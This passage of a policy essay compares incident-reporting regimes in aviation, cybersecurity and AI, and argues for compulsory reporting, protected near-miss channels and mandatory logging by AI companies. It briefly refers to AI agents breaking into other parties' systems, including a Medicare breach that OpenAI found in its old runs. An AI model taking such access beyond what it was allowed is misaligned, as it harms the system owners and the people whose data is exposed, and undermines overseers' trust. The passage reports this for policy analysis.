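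The US aviation regulator invited pilots to report hazards, but many did not trust an agency that could also punish them. Since 1976, NASA has collected the reports instead. It removes names, and the regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that pilots report promptly. These protections do not cover accidents or crimes, and operators must report accidents separately.

That system is voluntary, so Denmark is a better test of how a legal duty affects candour. In 2001 it required aviation staff to report incidents and shielded those who did so from punishment, except in cases such as gross negligence. Its air traffic control company received 980 reports in the first year, up from 15 the year before. Part of the rise came from the new system also accepting less serious events, but the legal duty evidently did not stop staff from reporting when they had little to fear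 from doing so.

In cybersecurity, fear of legal consequences has discouraged companies from keeping written records. Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods interviewed more than 60 people involved in responding to data breaches and reported in 2023 that lawyers often told investigators not to write down their findings or recommendations, in case they came out in court. The main cause was the threat of lawsuits, not mandatory reporting, but a reporting duty could add to that fear if a regulator's file became evidence against the company.

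AI companies can also avoid a damaging record by not looking for incidents. Deadlines under both Article 73 and SB 53 start when a company learns of an incident. OpenAI learned of the Medicare breach only because it searched its old runs, and a company that skipped the search would have had nothing to report. Heavy penalties for what such reviews uncover would discourage companies from doing them.

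The evidence favours compulsory reporting of serious harm and of any successful break-in to someone else's systems, along with a protected channel for reporting near misses, which a body without enforcement powers could run. Companies should have to keep logs whether or not anything has gone wrong, so that they can't avoid creating evidence by failing to investigate. Penalties for missing or altered logs should be heavier than those for a failure that is honestly reported. Aviation is an imperfect guide because its reports come mostly from individual professionals whose own lives are at stake, while reports about AI agents would come from competing companies advised by lawyers.
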